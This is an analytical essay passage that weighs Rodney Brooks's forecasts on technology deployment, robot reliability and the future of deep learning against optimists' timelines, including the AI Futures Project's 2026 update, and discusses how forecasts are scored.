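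Brooks forecasts the progress of quantum computers by extrapolating a past trend, a method he would criticise in someone predicting cheap robots. The largest number a quantum computer had split into its prime factors grew from 4 binary digits in 2001 to 35 in 2024. The numbers that protect internet traffic have at least 1,024. At 31 digits every 23 years, reaching 1,024 would take about another 730 years (Brooks says 500). But engineers are trying to correct the errors that limit today's machines. If they succeed, the machines could quickly become able to factor much larger numbers, and the slow progress so far would be a poor guide to future progress.

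### Twenty years and fifty years

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, Brooks thinks people make the error he calls speed of deployment when they see one of four processes happen quickly and expect the others to be as fast. He estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can build within a year. As an example of hype, he writes that no buses in San Francisco carried advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, but nearly every bus with an AI advertisement did by August 2026. Well-made software then takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world's economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

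Brooks's example for software is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991. It runs billions of phones and most of the computers behind websites, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Other software has spread much faster. Facebook, which started at one university, reached a billion users in under nine years.

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the share of people using something at time t, t₀ is when half of them use it, and k is how fast use spreads. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/k years, so if that takes 20 years, k is 0.22. On that curve, going from 1 to 40 percent would take 19 years. Generative AI reached nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The share who used it every working day was 9 percent, and growing from 1 percent to that level would take ten years on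 the same curve.

Brooks would answer that he means businesses rebuilding their operations around software, not people trying a chatbot, and 20 years is more plausible for that. He points out elsewhere that a new system of internet addresses, IPv6, was supposed to replace the old one by about 2003, but the old one still carried over half of all traffic in 2024. Replacing the internet's addresses requires thousands of organisations to act, and most of them gain little by going first, whereas one person can start using a chatbot alone. Generative AI is somewhere in between, and his 20 years may be right for hospitals and banks but far too long for programmers.

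Brooks's figure of 50 years is somewhat high even for his own examples, though they would support a claim of "decades". Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, and by about 1920 electric motors drove roughly half of the machinery in American factories. The first container ship sailed in 1956, and within about thirty years containers carried most of the manufactured goods traded between rich countries. Brooks counts from a later point, when a technology is already in use at scale, so his figure exceeds these cases by more than the dates suggest.

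A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years with generative AI. He replied that the reader was making the mistake of thinking "this time is different" and wanted to be among the chosen. That is a guess about the reader's motives, and it doesn't answer the question. Television went from almost no American homes in 1946 to well over half of them by 1955, so fast adoption would not be new. AI might also spread faster than earlier software because it can help install itself. A company that wants to connect a model to its old systems can ask the model to write the code.

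Brooks has a similar rule for reliability. Under his third law of robotics, a robot needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to succeed 99.9 percent of the time, and another ten years for each further tenfold cut in its failure rate. Generalist's robots cut their failure rate at servicing vacuums from 50 percent to 1 percent between two models announced five months apart. Those were the company's own tests of a simple job, and early gains in reliability are the easiest. But the law will need revising if the company reaches 99.99 percent in customers' buildings before the mid-2030s.

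### Will something replace big learning?

In the 2025 essay, Brooks expects the era of big learning to end but doesn't guess when. His tone is different when he returns to the question in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, published on 8 November 2026. He writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning are having "tremendous success after success". He adds that their progress may stall, but that nobody knows when or how far they can go.

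Brooks means the phrase about steam literally. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712 and later powered factories, ships and trains. From 1884, steam also drove turbines that generated electricity. Around 1900 steam stopped being the best solution to new problems, and cars and aeroplanes used other engines. Brooks concludes that researchers should already be working on successors to today's learning methods, because new methods take decades to develop.

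This is sensible advice and a much weaker claim than the ones he made in 2025, when he argued that LLMs could only predict likely words and that people had mistaken their fluency for reasoning. The argument from steam works just as well if LLMs can reason and prove theorems. It also gives investors little reason for regret, because steam was useful for nearly two centuries before new uses ran out, and power stations still depend on it.

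Brooks gives more specific reasons for expecting a successor in his January 2026 scorecard. Today's networks consist of simple units that compute

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + a₀)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, a₀ is an adjustable threshold and f squeezes the total into a fixed range. Researchers had settled on this design by 1960, and Brooks calls it extraordinarily primitive compared with what neuroscientists now know about real neurons. Training the largest networks costs billions of dollars, and their weights take up more than a terabyte, too much for a phone or most robots. So there is a great deal of money to be made by anyone who finds a better unit, a better way of arranging units or a better way of training them.

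The age of the design is a weak argument. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough network of such simple units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as anyone likes, so simple units don't prevent a network from computing complicated things. A better argument is that a network may need far more examples and electricity than a brain does to learn something. But the expense also encourages engineers to improve the existing methods, and smaller language models already run on phones.

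Brooks's forecasts are the best evidence of how long he thinks it will take to replace deep learning, and the date has moved later. In 2018 he expected something beyond deep learning by 2027. In his forecasts for 2036 he expects several candidates but no clear winner, and he has since added that displacing the current methods will take much longer still. He can keep both forecasts only by counting LLMs as something beyond deep learning. Taken at face value, the forecasts mean he now expects deep learning to dominate for at least nine years longer than he did in 2018, which is a large concession to the people he calls hypesters. It also means the essay's remark about the end of big learning has little practical importance for anyone investing today.

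That concession may be too cautious or not cautious enough. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research in August, and AI systems that can do research might find a replacement for themselves sooner than people would. They might equally improve the present methods so much that nobody has a reason to switch.

### Brooks and the optimists

Brooks often compares his forecasts with those of executives, and his have been much more accurate. He keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that were circulating in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none had come true. In early 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. In late 2024 Musk said that unsupervised self-driving would begin in Texas and California the following year. By Brooks's count, it was the eleventh year in a row that Musk had made the same promise for the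 next year. In October 2025 Musk said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by December. A month later the plan was to double a fleet of about 30 cars, each of which still had an employee in the front seat.

Promoters have made similar mistakes about AI. Brooks recalls that in 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Brooks writes that demand for radiologists is now higher than ever and that they use deep learning as a tool.

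Musk's timetables are easy to beat, however, and counting hits and misses favours those who forecast delay. Forecasts can also be compared by how many years they were off. Suppose someone in 2018 had predicted that people in San Francisco would be hailing driverless taxis by 2021. If Brooks is right that such a service existed by 2024, that prediction was three years out, while his own "no earlier than 2032" was at least eight years out. The 2021 prediction would count as a miss, but it would have been more useful to a city planner than Brooks's.

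Other sceptics also grade their own forecasts generously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct, including one that AI with general human-level ability would not arrive that year, contrary to Musk's prediction. For 2026 he forecast that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product", which has held up well. He also expected people to remember 2025 as the year the AI bubble peaked. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations have since risen severalfold, although he did say prices might rise before they fell.

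The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, is a more serious opponent than Musk because it publishes probabilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the group sharply shortened its forecasts. All the forecasters in the update now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

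Anyone can score a forecast like that with a simple rule:

penalty = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An author who gave 65 percent will incur a penalty of about 0.12 if it happens and 0.42 if it doesn't. A sceptic who gave 5 percent would incur 0.90 or almost nothing. Over many forecasts, the rule rewards people who are confident only when they should be. Brooks gives no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether he was nearly certain that driverless taxis would take until 2032 or merely thought it likely.

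The date in the group's forecast hasn't arrived yet, and a large revision in a short time suggests that the group's estimates are sensitive to each new piece of evidence. But the group and Brooks can't both be right for long. Two of his open forecasts are that no robot before 2048 will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and that none before 2050 will understand its own existence, or people's, the way a six-year-old understands people. A robot also needs a body, so his forecasts could hold for a few years after software becomes superhuman. However, if AI outperforms experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027, it would be very hard to believe that two more decades will pass without a machine as clever as a dog.
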